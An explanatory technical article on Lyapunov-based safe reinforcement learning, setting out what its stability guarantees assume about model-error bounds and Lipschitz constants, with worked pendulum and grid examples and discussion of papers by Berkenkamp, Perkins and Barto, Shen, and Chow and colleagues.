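# Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning: what its guarantees assume about model error and Lipschitz constants, and how far those assumptions are checked

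## Lyapunov functions, model error and Lipschitz constants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning adds the Lyapunov function, a long-established tool from control theory, to guarantee that a machine run by a learned controller will settle at a chosen goal and stay there.

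The guarantees are theorems, and the two premises that matter most here are that the learned model of the machine is never wrong by more than a stated amount and that certain functions never change faster than a stated rate. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) remarks in passing that researchers rarely verify such premises empirically.

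### A pendulum and the trouble with trial and error

An inverted pendulum is a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at its pivot, and the task is to keep it upright. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity. The action is the torque u that the motor applies. A policy, or controller, is a rule that picks the action from the state. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. For the pendulum they follow from an equation that appears in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) and many other papers:

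mℓ²·θ̈ = mgℓ·sin θ − c·θ̇ + u

Here m is the mass, ℓ the length of the rod, g the acceleration due to gravity and c the friction. Because computers act at intervals, much of the literature uses discrete time steps, with the form x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the next state.

If gravity exerts a torque of 1 newton-metre on a pendulum when its rod is horizontal, and the motor can supply at most 0.5, then a pendulum at rest more than 30 degrees from upright will fall under any policy, because gravity's torque beyond that angle exceeds the motor's (sin 30° = 0.5). *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) limits the torque of its simulated pendulum in this way.

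The designer seldom knows f exactly. Berkenkamp and colleagues write it as a known part from physics plus an unknown remainder. In their experiment, the known part had too low a mass and no friction, and the program had to learn the remainder from measurements. Below, "model" means the learned approximation and "true dynamics" means f.

An ordinary reinforcement learning program would discover the 30-degree limit by letting the pendulum fall many times. This does no damage in simulation but may destroy a real machine. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning yields optimal policies only in the long run, and that the policies it tries on the way can break the system or harm its surroundings. Their example is a self-driving car, which random exploratory actions would almost certainly crash. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) therefore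 ask for guarantees during learning as well as for the finished policy. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that even harmless trials wear out hardware.

### The decrease condition

Showing directly that a policy keeps the pendulum up would require following every trajectory from every starting state forever. A Lyapunov function replaces this with a test of a single step.

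A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The decrease condition requires this number to be smaller at the next state than at the present one, or V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x), where π is the policy and f(x, π(x)) is the next state. For a pendulum, V has to depend on velocity as well as angle, because a pendulum that leans 5 degrees and is moving outwards will lean further a moment later, even if the policy is about to bring it back. Berkenkamp and colleagues say energy is a good candidate for mechanical systems, though in their own experiments they used the long-run cost that reinforcement learning already computes.

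Suppose that the set of states where V is at most some number c (a "level set") is bounded, that the dynamics are continuous, and that the decrease condition holds everywhere in the set except at the goal. From any state in the set, the next state has a smaller V, so it is also in the set, and the trajectory never leaves. V keeps decreasing along the trajectory but cannot go below zero, so it converges to a limit. If that limit were above zero, the trajectory would keep returning close to some state at which the continuous dynamics produced no decrease, and the condition rules such states out. So V goes to zero and the state goes to the goal.

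A set is a region of attraction if trajectories that start in it never leave and eventually converge. A certificate is a Lyapunov function together with an argument that the decrease condition holds on a stated region. The certified region is usually smaller than the true one, which is harmless, but certifying too large a region is dangerous because it includes states from which the system may leave the region or fail to converge.

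Authors differ on how strong a form of stability they require. Brunke and colleagues distinguish a system that stays close to the desired state from one that converges to it. The system stays close if V never increases, and it converges if V strictly decreases.

Stability is also different from obeying a constraint. Suppose the pendulum must not lean more than 20 degrees. It can swing out to 25 degrees and still return to rest, which is stable but breaks the rule. It can also rock forever between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right, keeping the rule without ever converging. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) assigns Lyapunov functions to stability and barrier functions to constraints. In its convention, a barrier function is negative inside the permitted set and zero at its edge, and a limit on how fast it may rise towards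 zero keeps the state inside. One certificate can cover both stability and the constraint when the level set of V fits within the 20-degree limit. Not every Lyapunov method guarantees convergence, though. The review also covers methods that use a Lyapunov function to cap an expected total cost, which is a constraint.

### Model error, average and worst case

Every step so far used the true dynamics, but the designer has only a model. Model error is the distance between the next state the model predicts and the actual next state. An error bound is a number, or a function of the state, that the model error does not exceed, either always or with a stated probability.

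A bound that the model's error must never exceed has to cover the largest error, which can be much larger than the average. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 recorded steps not used in training. Its prediction of the next angle is off by 0.001 radians on 990 of them and by 0.1 radians on the other ten. The average error is about 0.002 radians, and the largest is about fifty times that.

A pendulum described by its angle θ alone, which is reasonable if friction is very heavy, shows how this affects a certificate. In this example, the model predicts that the policy shrinks the angle to nine tenths of its value at each step, and V is θ². If the model error can reach e, the next angle can be as large as 0.9|θ| + e, so V is guaranteed to decrease only where |θ| exceeds 10e. With e = 0.002, the decrease condition holds everywhere beyond 0.02 radians, about one degree from upright. With e = 0.1,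 it holds only beyond 1 radian, or 57 degrees. This pendulum's motor is too weak beyond 30 degrees, so the certificate is useless even though the average error looked excellent.

The literature uses similar names for average and worst-case model error. Chandra and colleagues measure the average error over held-out transitions, scaled by the size of the next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a worst-case error bound that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, simultaneously for all states, actions and stages of learning. Measuring the average error does not show that this assumption holds.

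Even a valid worst-case bound guarantees only that the state gets close to the goal. In the example with e = 0.002, the angle shrinks until it is within 0.02 radians and then may keep changing within that range indefinitely. *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes the same effect for a learned model inside a planner, where bounded model error makes the state converge to an area around the goal whose size depends partly on the error. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) accounts for this in its definition by requiring the Lyapunov function to decrease only outside a small ball around the goal.

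Full convergence is possible if the error shrinks as the state approaches the goal. If the error were at most 5% of the angle, for example, each step would still reduce the angle to 0.95 of its value or less, however small the angle was. Wei and colleagues, who work in continuous time, derive a bound of this form from the rate at which the mismatch between model and reality can change with the state, provided the mismatch is zero at the goal. They state that the guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", and they do not address how to find that bound.

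### Lipschitz constants, and whose they are

The Lipschitz constant of a function φ is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. It is the smallest L for which ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the region it covers. For V = θ², increasing θ from 0.9 to 1.0 raises V from 0.81 to 1, so V changes 1.9 times as much as θ. The constant is 2 over all angles up to 1 radian but only 0.2 over angles up to 0.1 radians, and there is no finite constant over the whole number line. A global constant covers the entire domain in question, while a local one covers a neighbourhood. Local constants are smaller and so permit less cautious conclusions, but they stop applying once the state leaves that neighbourhood. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*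 (2025) therefore re-estimates local constants of its dynamics at every step, and leaves global ones to future work.

Some systems have no Lipschitz constant. If the pendulum can hit a hard stop, for example, two almost identical states can lead to next velocities with opposite signs, because one reaches the stop within the next step and rebounds while the other does not quite reach it. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude discontinuous systems because a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour in them.

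The proofs use Lipschitz constants because a computer can test the decrease condition point by point at only finitely many states. Suppose V falls by 0.05 at one tested state, and the one-step change in V has a Lipschitz constant of 4. Then V falls at every state less than 0.0125 away. If the real constant is 10, that distance is only 0.005, and a grid spaced for a constant of 4 has gaps where the condition may fail.

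The one-step change in V, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), depends on the Lyapunov function, the policy and the true dynamics. Their Lipschitz constants combine into the one required for the grid, but some are harder to obtain than others.

The designer writes down or trains the Lyapunov function V and the policy, so both have explicit formulas. For a neural network with common activation functions, multiplying the largest stretch factors of the layers gives an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. A network whose three layers have factors 2, 3 and 1.5 has a constant of at most 9, and often much less. The designer can also limit the constant in advance by dividing each layer's weights by their stretch factor during training (spectral normalisation). Wei and colleagues use networks with built-in limits for both functions. The limit restricts V very little, since a Lyapunov function multiplied by any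 positive number is still a Lyapunov function. A tight limit on the policy can make control worse, because a torque that responds too weakly to the angle may not catch the pendulum, and Wei and colleagues suggest looser limits for the policy.

The Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics depends on the machine itself. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that a Lipschitz constant for an unknown function can come from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation. For the pendulum, the slope of sin θ never exceeds 1, so anyone who knows the length of the rod can bound the effect of gravity, but the effect of a sticky bearing is harder to bound.

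Chandra and colleagues use spectral normalisation to limit how abruptly the Lyapunov network and the "world model", a learned simulator of the traffic, can respond. This places no limit on the true dynamics of the traffic.

### Gaussian processes and safe Bayesian optimisation

Several of the proofs take their error bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, and uses linear algebra to update on data. σ grows with distance from densely measured regions. For example, a model of the pendulum might have a σ of 0.004 radians near upright and 0.05 radians at 25 degrees, where it has hardly any data.

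The error bound is then β·σ, with a scaling factor β. With β = 3, the pendulum model's bound is 0.012 radians near upright and 0.15 at 25 degrees. Introductory statistics suggests that β = 2 covers about 95% of cases, but that figure concerns one input at a time, and a safety proof needs the bound at all inputs and all times together. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula most common in analyses of this kind:

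β = ‖f‖ₖ + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

In this formula, f is the function to be learned, R is the scale of the measurement noise, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ measures how much the data so far could reveal about f.

The remaining term, ‖f‖ₖ, is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. Functions in this space are sums of copies of the kernel, with weights αᵢ at centres xᵢ, or limits of such sums. The squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. If the kernel is a bump of height 1, two bumps far apart with heights 3 and 4 have a norm of 5, and rapid wiggles increase the norm. By the formula, β is at least as large as the norm, so understating the norm makes the error bound too narrow. For a differentiable kernel, a bound on the norm also implies a Lipschitz constant, as Berkenkamp and colleagues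 note. An engineer can interpret a Lipschitz constant as a rate of change, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a number for the norm, outside trivial cases.

Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the same tools for a narrower task, which is to tune a controller's settings by experiment while trying never to test an unsafe one. The Gaussian process models a performance score as a function of the settings and does not model the dynamics. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this type, starts from settings that the user knows to be safe and computes a lower limit on the score, μ − β·σ. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to decide which nearby settings also count as safe. If the lower limit at one setting is 0.75, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the constant is 2, every setting within 0.125 joins the safe set. Of the safe settings that might be the best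 or might enlarge the set, SafeOpt tests the one whose score is most uncertain. Evidence from this field applies to learned dynamics to the extent that both depend on a β·σ bound and on the norm used to derive it.

### Assumed, estimated, enforced, proved

A premise about model error or a Lipschitz constant can have one of four statuses in a paper.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
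| Assumed | The authors take it for granted | Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics in Berkenkamp and colleagues |
| Estimated | The authors infer it from samples | The RKHS norm in Tokmak and colleagues |
| Enforced | The design makes it true | Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function and policy in Wei and colleagues |
| Proved | A complete argument or computation establishes it | An upper limit on a finished network's Lipschitz constant, multiplied out from its weights |

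An estimate usually requires an assumption of its own. Tokmak and colleagues generate random functions that fit the data, compute their norms and choose one of the larger norms as the bound. Their guarantee holds if the norm of the unknown function behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the computed norms, which they state as an assumption.

Each premise has its own status, so one paper can contain several. In Wei and colleagues' paper, the design enforces the Lipschitz constants of both networks, and a computer search is meant to prove the decrease condition over a whole region. Wei and colleagues assume the bound on the model error, which is an input to the decrease condition.

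## How a stability guarantee is proved from a learned model

Perkins and Barto (2002) proved an early guarantee of this kind without a learned model. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a learning program chooses only among controllers that a designer built beforehand, all of which lower the same Lyapunov function V. The goal is to reach a target set T, for example the states close to upright. In their first theorem, if every permitted action either brings the system into T or lowers V by at least Δ, the system enters T from state x within V(x)/Δ steps, rounded up. V is positive everywhere outside T, so a system that starts at V = 3 and loses at least 0.5 per step must enter T within six steps, since V would otherwise fall to zero or below. A second theorem covers random systems, in which V drops by Δ with only some minimum probability at each step. If V also has an upper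 limit, the system still reaches T eventually with probability 1, though no fixed number of steps is enough to guarantee it.

Neither proof depends on how the program picks its actions, so both hold even while the program is still exploring at random. But the designer has to know the dynamics well enough to show that every controller lowers V. Perkins and Barto had the exact equation for their pendulum, with mass, length and gravity all equal to 1. They point out that a real machine may differ too much from the idealised problem for the solution to hold.

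Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a learned model and a bound on its error. Their proof first extends what holds for the model's predicted next state to the true next state, at a single tested state. It then extends the result from finitely many tested states to all the others.

### From the predicted state to the true one

Take one state x and the action π(x). The model predicts the next state μ, and the true next state is f. The first assumption is the error bound

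‖f − μ‖₁ ≤ β·σ

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors in the coordinates of the state. If V has the Lipschitz constant L_v, then V cannot differ between μ and f by more than L_v times their distance:

|V(f) − V(μ)| ≤ L_v·β·σ

So the Lyapunov value at the true next state is at most

u(x) = V(μ) + L_v·β·σ

A computer can evaluate every term on the right-hand side. If u(x) is smaller than V(x), the decrease condition holds at x, even if the system has never visited x.

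For the pendulum model of the previous section, β·σ was 0.012 radians near upright and 0.15 at 25 degrees. With L_v = 2, the true V is sure to fall only if the model predicts a drop in V of more than 0.024 near upright, or more than 0.30 at 25 degrees.

The theory also assumes that a Lyapunov function V is given. This assumption is fairly harmless. A badly chosen V makes the test fail at states that are safe, so the certified region is small or empty, but it does not make the test pass wrongly, provided that L_v is correct.

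In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues had earlier proved a continuous-time version for a fixed policy. In that version, the rate of change of V, which is the slope of V multiplied by the velocity of the state, must be negative. An error of β·σ in the velocity therefore shifts this rate by at most the slope at x times β·σ. The discrete-time version has to use L_v, the steepest slope anywhere in the region, because the predicted and true next states may be some distance apart.

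### From grid points to every state

The computer tests a grid of points chosen so that every state lies within a distance τ of one of them. Let x be any state, and suppose the test succeeded at its nearest grid point, p.

The starting value V(x) may be lower than V(p), by at most L_v·τ. The policy may also choose a different action at x, and that action differs by at most L_π·τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. State and action together then differ by at most (L_π + 1)·τ. The true dynamics, with constant L_f, can turn this into a difference of L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ between the next states, and V can multiply it by L_v once more. Adding the two effects gives L_Δv·τ, with

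L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v

If V drops by more than L_Δv·τ at p, it therefore drops at x too. The test at a grid point becomes

u(p) < V(p) − L_Δv·τ

If every grid point in the level set {V ≤ c} passes the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the decrease condition holds throughout the level set and the level set is a region of attraction (Theorem 2 of Berkenkamp and colleagues). The nearest grid point to a state near the edge can lie just outside the level set, so a careful implementation also tests such outside points.

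The assumption of Lipschitz dynamics enters through L_f, which is the sum of the constants of the known physics and of the unknown remainder.

The formula can be very conservative because it does not account for cancellation between the policy and the dynamics. Suppose the dynamics are x′ = 1.1x + u and the policy is u = −0.6x. The controlled system is then x′ = 0.5x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, but L_f·(L_π + 1) is 1.1 × 1.6 = 1.76. With L_v = 1, the formula gives L_Δv = 2.76 when 1.5 would be enough, so the grid has to be almost twice as fine as it would be with 1.5.

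### A worked example

Let the state be a single number between −1 and 1, and let V(x) = |x|, so L_v = 1. Under the policy, the model predicts a next state of 0.5x, with an error bound of 0.1 everywhere. The true controlled system has a Lipschitz constant of 0.6, which replaces L_f·(L_π + 1), so L_Δv = 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

At x = 0.4, the model predicts 0.2. The true next state is at most 0.3, so V drops by at least 0.1. The test requires 1.6·τ < 0.1, so τ must be below 0.0625.

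At other states the guaranteed drop is 0.5|x| − 0.1. With τ = 0.05, the test requires a drop of more than 0.08, so grid points pass when |x| exceeds 0.36. Twenty points, at ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on up to ±0.95, cover the whole interval. The twelve outermost points pass, which proves the decrease for every state with |x| between 0.4 and 1.

Now suppose the true error is 0.3 and the real system is x′ = 0.5x + 0.3. From 0.4 the state moves to 0.5, so V rises where the certificate guarantees that it falls. The state then moves to 0.55 and 0.575 and settles at 0.6. The same twelve grid points still pass, because the test uses only the model and the number 0.1. The Lipschitz premise also remains true, since the real constant is 0.5. This failure is mild because the state stays between −1 and 1. With an error of 0.6, a state at 1 would move to 1.1 and leave the region.

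If the Lipschitz constant is wrong, the guarantee can fail between grid points. For example, if τ = 0.06 and two neighbouring grid points are 0.40 and 0.52, the test requires a drop of more than 0.096. The guaranteed drops are 0.10 and 0.16, so both points pass. But if the real constant is 3 instead of 0.6, V can rise between them even when the error bound is correct at both points. The next state from 0.40 can be 0.30, so the next state from 0.46, halfway between the points, can be 0.30 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.48. With the correct constant, L_Δv would be 4, and both points would pass only if τ were below 0.025.

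In that last case the model predicts 0.23 at 0.46, so its error there is 0.25, which also breaks the error bound, so the two premises overlap. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume the error bound for all states, but the proof uses it only at the grid points and relies on L_f in between. If the bound does hold for all states, then u(x) limits the next Lyapunov value at every state, and the designer knows every function in u. The designer could then space the grid using those functions' Lipschitz constants, and Theorem 2 would not need L_f. A Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics is needed when the error bound has been verified only at certain points.

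### Close to the goal

No grid can certify the decrease all the way to the goal. V is zero there, so the test would require u to be less than −L_Δv·τ, but u is never negative. The test also fails at any grid point where V is at most L_Δv·τ, because V cannot fall by more than its own value. A finer grid only shrinks the region where the test fails.

The fourth assumption, a safe initial policy, fills this gap. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a policy π₀ already known to bring the system to the goal from every state in some small set S₀. They argue that a designer can often derive such a policy from the system's physics, since most models are accurate locally and become less accurate further away.

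In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues add S₀ to the level set that the grid certifies. The 2017 proof gets the same result by starting the upper limit u at a value that passes the test for states in S₀ under π₀. At the goal, this amounts to recording a next Lyapunov value below zero, which is impossible, so the step is best read as exempting these states from the test. According to the appendix, the proof does this because a safe initial policy may not meet the strict decrease requirement.

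With S₀ exempt, finitely many grid points remain, and each passes the decrease test by a positive margin. If the smallest margin is m, V falls by at least m at every step outside S₀, so by Perkins and Barto's counting argument the system enters S₀ after a limited number of steps. After that, convergence depends on the assumption about π₀. The exemption covers only the actions that π₀ would take, so an improved policy must either take the same actions as π₀ inside S₀ or have its own local convergence argument.

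As the previous section showed, a constant error bound guarantees only that the state gets close to the goal. No proof could guarantee more, because the system x′ = 0.5x + 0.1 fits every number in the worked example but settles at 0.2. Those numbers are enough to prove only that the state converges to the neighbourhood |x| ≤ 0.2.

Zero is not an equilibrium of this system, which moves from 0 to 0.1. To rule out such cases, the 2016 paper assumes that the goal is an equilibrium of the true dynamics. Without this assumption, it states, "there is no hope to prove" that the goal attracts, though one could still show that the state stays bounded. In the example, the assumption would be enough to prove stability without the learned model, because with a Lipschitz constant of 0.6 each step would shrink the state to at most 0.6 of its size. This argument does not work for most systems, because the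 distance from the goal need not shrink at each step. For example, a well-controlled pendulum that starts upright with some speed leans further for several steps before it comes back.

### What the grid costs

The one-dimensional worked example needed 20 grid points for τ = 0.05. A machine with six state variables, such as the angles and velocities of three joints, needs a six-dimensional grid. If each variable is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a state in the middle of a grid cell is half a spacing from the nearest grid point in every coordinate, and the distance ‖·‖₁ adds up these six differences. Keeping the total at 0.05 requires a spacing one-sixth as large as in the one-dimensional grid, which means 120 points along each axis and 120⁶, or about 3 trillion, in all. At a million tests per second, checking one policy would take about 35 days. Halving τ would multiply the number of points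 by 64.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the check need not run in real time, because a policy that has passed it remains safe to use indefinitely. They also suggest using a grid that is fine only where necessary. One reviewer of the 2017 conference paper was not satisfied and thought it would be better to admit that the running time could be exponential in the dimension. Another asked how the grid affects the guarantees. If the constants are right, a coarse grid leaves the guarantee valid but shrinks the region it applies to. In the worked example with τ = 0.05, the model and its error bound alone would support a decrease beyond 0.2, but the check on the grid can certify it only from 0.4 outwards.

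More data shrinks β·σ but not L_Δv·τ, which only a finer grid reduces. In the worked example, even with a perfect model, grid points where |x| is 0.16 or less would still fail the test.

### Improving the policy and collecting data

So far the policy has been fixed. In reinforcement learning it changes, and Theorem 3 of Berkenkamp and colleagues extends the guarantee to each new version. After the n-th round of data, the algorithm looks for the policy π_n and the level c_n that give the largest level set in which every grid point passes. If R(π_n) is the true region of attraction of that policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ

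{V ≤ c_n} ⊆ R(π_n) for every n

The probability of failure does not build up from round to round, because the error bound covers all states, actions and rounds together. Every certificate the algorithm issues is correct as long as this bound holds, but any of them may be wrong otherwise.

Finding the best policy in this sense is intractable in general. The practical version of the algorithm improves the policy by gradient descent, then computes the level set that passes. If that set has shrunk, the user can go back to the previous policy.

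To improve the model, the algorithm has to try actions that the current policy would not take. It allows an action u in state x only if the upper bound on V at the next state is at most c_n. The system then lands inside the certified region, and π_n can bring it back. Among the allowed pairs of state and action, the algorithm picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

By Theorem 4, three claims about this procedure hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Let S_n be the set of permitted state-action pairs.

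- {V ≤ c_n} ⊆ R(π_n), as before.
- f(x, u) ∈ R(π_n) for every pair (x, u) in S_n, so no experiment takes the system out of the region of attraction.
- R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ S_n ⊆ R̄₀(S₀), where R̄_ε(S₀) is the set that an ideal explorer would reach if it started from the same initial set, knew the Lipschitz constants and could learn V at the next state to within ε.

The third claim means that the algorithm eventually explores as much as the ideal explorer does, without counting an unsafe pair as safe. "Eventually" refers to a number of measurements n*, the smallest for which

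n*/(β²·γ) ≥ C·q·(N + 1)·L_v²/ε²

Here q is the number of state variables, N is the number of pairs on the grid that the ideal explorer could reach, C depends on the noise, and β and γ are as in the previous section. The printed theorem divides by L_v², but the corollaries leading up to it multiply by L_v², which must be right because a steeper V requires a more accurate model. The theorem also introduces n* but doesn't mention it in the three claims, and a conference reviewer asked how it was used. The explanation after the theorem connects n* to the left-hand inclusion. Because n* grows with the number of grid pairs, the result mainly proves that exploration finishes and gives little information about how soon. It also assumes that the system can be driven to any state in the certified region, which the authors concede is not always true.

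For Theorem 4 the model must be a Gaussian process, and the unknown part of the dynamics must have an RKHS norm of at most B. This assumption supplies the scaling factor

β = B + 4R·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The newer formula for β has the same form as the one in the previous section, with a larger number in front of the root. The 2016 paper relied on an older result, in which β is the square root of 2B² + 300·γ·ln³(n/δ). For the same system, with B = 5, R = 0.1, γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 50 measurements, the newer formula gives a β of about 6.5 and the older one about 994. Even the newer formula is cautious, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead in their pendulum experiment.

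In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues also derive the Lipschitz constant that B implies for the unknown part g. They start from the inequality

(g(x) − g(x′))² ≤ B²·(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

in which k is the kernel and x′ stands for any second state. For the common bell-shaped kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the bracket is at most (x − x′)², so B itself is a Lipschitz constant for g. A B that is too small therefore spoils two premises together, because anyone who computes L_f from it will also make the grid too coarse.

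### The same inequality in a 2026 result

In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use almost the same step to get from a decrease under the model to a decrease in reality. They study random systems, in which no policy can bring every run to the same state, so they require instead that the distribution of states across many runs settle on a target distribution. They describe the distribution with a few numbers ω, such as its mean and standard deviation. These numbers evolve without randomness, so ω can replace the state x, and a function U(ω) can replace V.

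Their transfer theorem is

U(F(ω)) − U(ω) ≤ −s(‖ω − ω*‖) + Δ

where F gives the true next ω under the learned policy, ω* is the target, and s is the decrease that the model guarantees at a given distance from the target. The error term Δ is an upper limit on Δ_f + 2Δ_U. The proof goes from the true change in U to the model's version of it and back. Replacing the true next ω by the predicted one changes U by at most Δ_f. Replacing U there by its learned approximation costs at most Δ_U. Under the model, the approximation then falls by at least s. Returning from the approximation to U at the present ω costs Δ_U again.

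Δ_f corresponds to L_v·β·σ. The other two terms appear because U is the best achievable long-run cost under the true dynamics, which the learner can only approximate, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues take V as given. In the worked example above, Δ_U is zero, Δ_f is 0.1 and s is half the distance from the goal, so the theorem guarantees a decrease at distances greater than 0.2, as before. Shen and colleagues call the remaining neighbourhood the residual set and prove full convergence only if the error term is zero or shrinks fast enough towards the target.

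The theorem assumes that the error bounds hold and that both the true and the modelled system stay inside the region where those bounds apply. Shen and colleagues write that anyone using the theorem must establish these conditions for their own learning procedure. The theorem applies only to a finished policy, whereas Theorem 4 of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers exploration.

Shen and colleagues tested how tight such a certificate is on a linear system with one state variable and Gaussian noise, whose true dynamics they knew. For each of several dataset sizes, they trained 50 models and used the largest error term among 49 of them as the bound. With 100 transitions they obtained no certificate, because five of the 50 runs failed the required checks. The residual set had a radius of 1.3 with 200 transitions and 0.52 with 800. With 800 transitions, the system actually settled about 0.0009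 from the target, more than 500 times closer than the certificate guaranteed. It did not settle exactly on the target because the action that would hold it there under the model does not quite do so in reality.

All these error terms came from comparing the learned model with the true one. Shen and colleagues also trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but computed no certificates for them.

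## Guarantees of Lyapunov methods without a dynamics model

Proofs that use a learned model all need a bound on the model's error. Other methods called Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning do not learn a dynamics model, and their theorems use neither an error bound nor a Lipschitz constant, so there is no need to check either. They rely on other assumptions, however, and several of the methods guarantee something weaker than stability.

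### A budget for unsafe events

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) use a constrained Markov decision process in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the policy should minimise the expected total of some cost. The constrained version adds a constraint cost d(x), whose expected total from the starting state x₀ must not exceed a limit d₀.

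Their test problem is a robot that crosses a grid of 25 by 25 cells. Each move uses fuel, 5% of moves go in an unintended direction, and every visit to an obstacle cell adds 1 to the constraint cost. With d₀ = 5, the robot may hit five obstacles per run on average. A policy that hits no obstacles in nine out of ten runs and 50 in the tenth satisfies this limit.

The Lyapunov function L is never negative, equals zero once the run has ended, and satisfies L(x₀) ≤ d₀. At every other state it must also satisfy

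d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

where E averages over the possible next states x′. L(x) works like the budget left at x. Each step pays d(x) out of the budget, and what remains must cover the expected budget at the next state. Adding up these inequalities over a run shows that the expected total spending is at most L(x₀), so any policy that satisfies the inequality at every state keeps within the limit.

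This is a one-step test, like the decrease condition, but L does not have to fall at states where d(x) is zero. A robot that wanders among free cells until time runs out passes the test without reaching its destination.

To construct L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already respects the limit. They add a slack ε(x) ≥ 0 to the constraint cost at each state and let L(x) be the expected total of d + ε under the baseline. A linear program, which maximises a sum under linear constraints, then finds the largest total slack for which L(x₀) is still at most d₀. Its solution puts all the slack on the state that the baseline visits least. If the slack has to be the same everywhere, the solution is

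ε = (d₀ − D(x₀)) / (expected number of steps)

where D(x₀) is the baseline's expected constraint cost.

Suppose the baseline hits 2 obstacles on average in 30 steps. Then ε = 3/30 = 0.1. At a free cell from which the baseline averages one more hit and ten more steps, L is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The baseline's next move leads to an average L of 1.9. If a shortcut leads to a cell where L is 2.3, the new policy may take it with probability up to 0.25, because 0.25 × 2.3 + 0.75 × 1.9 = 2.

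### Feasible policies and optimal ones

Safe policy iteration alternates between recomputing L from the current policy and finding the lowest-cost policy that L allows. Chow and colleagues prove that if the starting policy stays within the limit, every later policy does too, and that the ordinary cost never rises from one policy to the next. They prove convergence only after adding regularising terms to both steps. Safe value iteration, which updates the cost estimates without fully evaluating each policy, also keeps every policy within the limit, but its theorem does not guarantee steady improvement.

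These results require a finite number of states, a maximum length for each run, a feasible starting policy and the exact transition probabilities, which are needed to compute E[L(x′)]. Requiring exact probabilities amounts to assuming zero model error, so the results need no error bound. They also need no Lipschitz constant, because the algorithm checks all 625 cells, leaving no states unchecked.

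Optimality is much harder to guarantee. The set of policies that L permits is sure to contain an optimal one only if the baseline is close to optimal already. The measure of closeness is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical action probabilities and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If runs last up to 200 steps, as in the grid experiments, and the baseline's expected constraint cost is 2, the distance must be at most

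(5 − 2) / (2 × 200²) = 0.0000375

at every state. Two deterministic policies this close are identical. The full condition includes another requirement, which can be stricter still. Chow and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify and that their algorithms have no optimality guarantee, though they often found near-optimal policies in practice. The safety result does not depend on it.

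In the planning experiments, where the algorithms knew the transition probabilities, safe policy iteration stayed within the limit at every obstacle density up to 50%. The usual alternative, the Lagrangian method, penalizes constraint cost with an adjustable weight. It came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacle density increased.

### From tables to neural networks

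A table with one entry per state is impossible for camera images or joint angles, so Chow and colleagues also train neural networks on recorded transitions. One network estimates the remaining constraint cost, a second estimates the remaining number of steps, and L is calculated from both estimates. Another network imitates the improved policy. This method doesn't need the transition probabilities, but the proof no longer applies to it. Chow and colleagues expect the safety property to hold if the networks' errors are low.

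By the budget argument, if the learned L and policy violate the inequality by at most e at each state, the expected constraint cost over 100 steps can reach L(x₀) + 100e. With L(x₀) = 5 and e = 0.05, it can reach 10, which is twice the limit. A guarantee therefore still requires establishing an error bound, but for the learned Lyapunov function and policy instead of a learned model.

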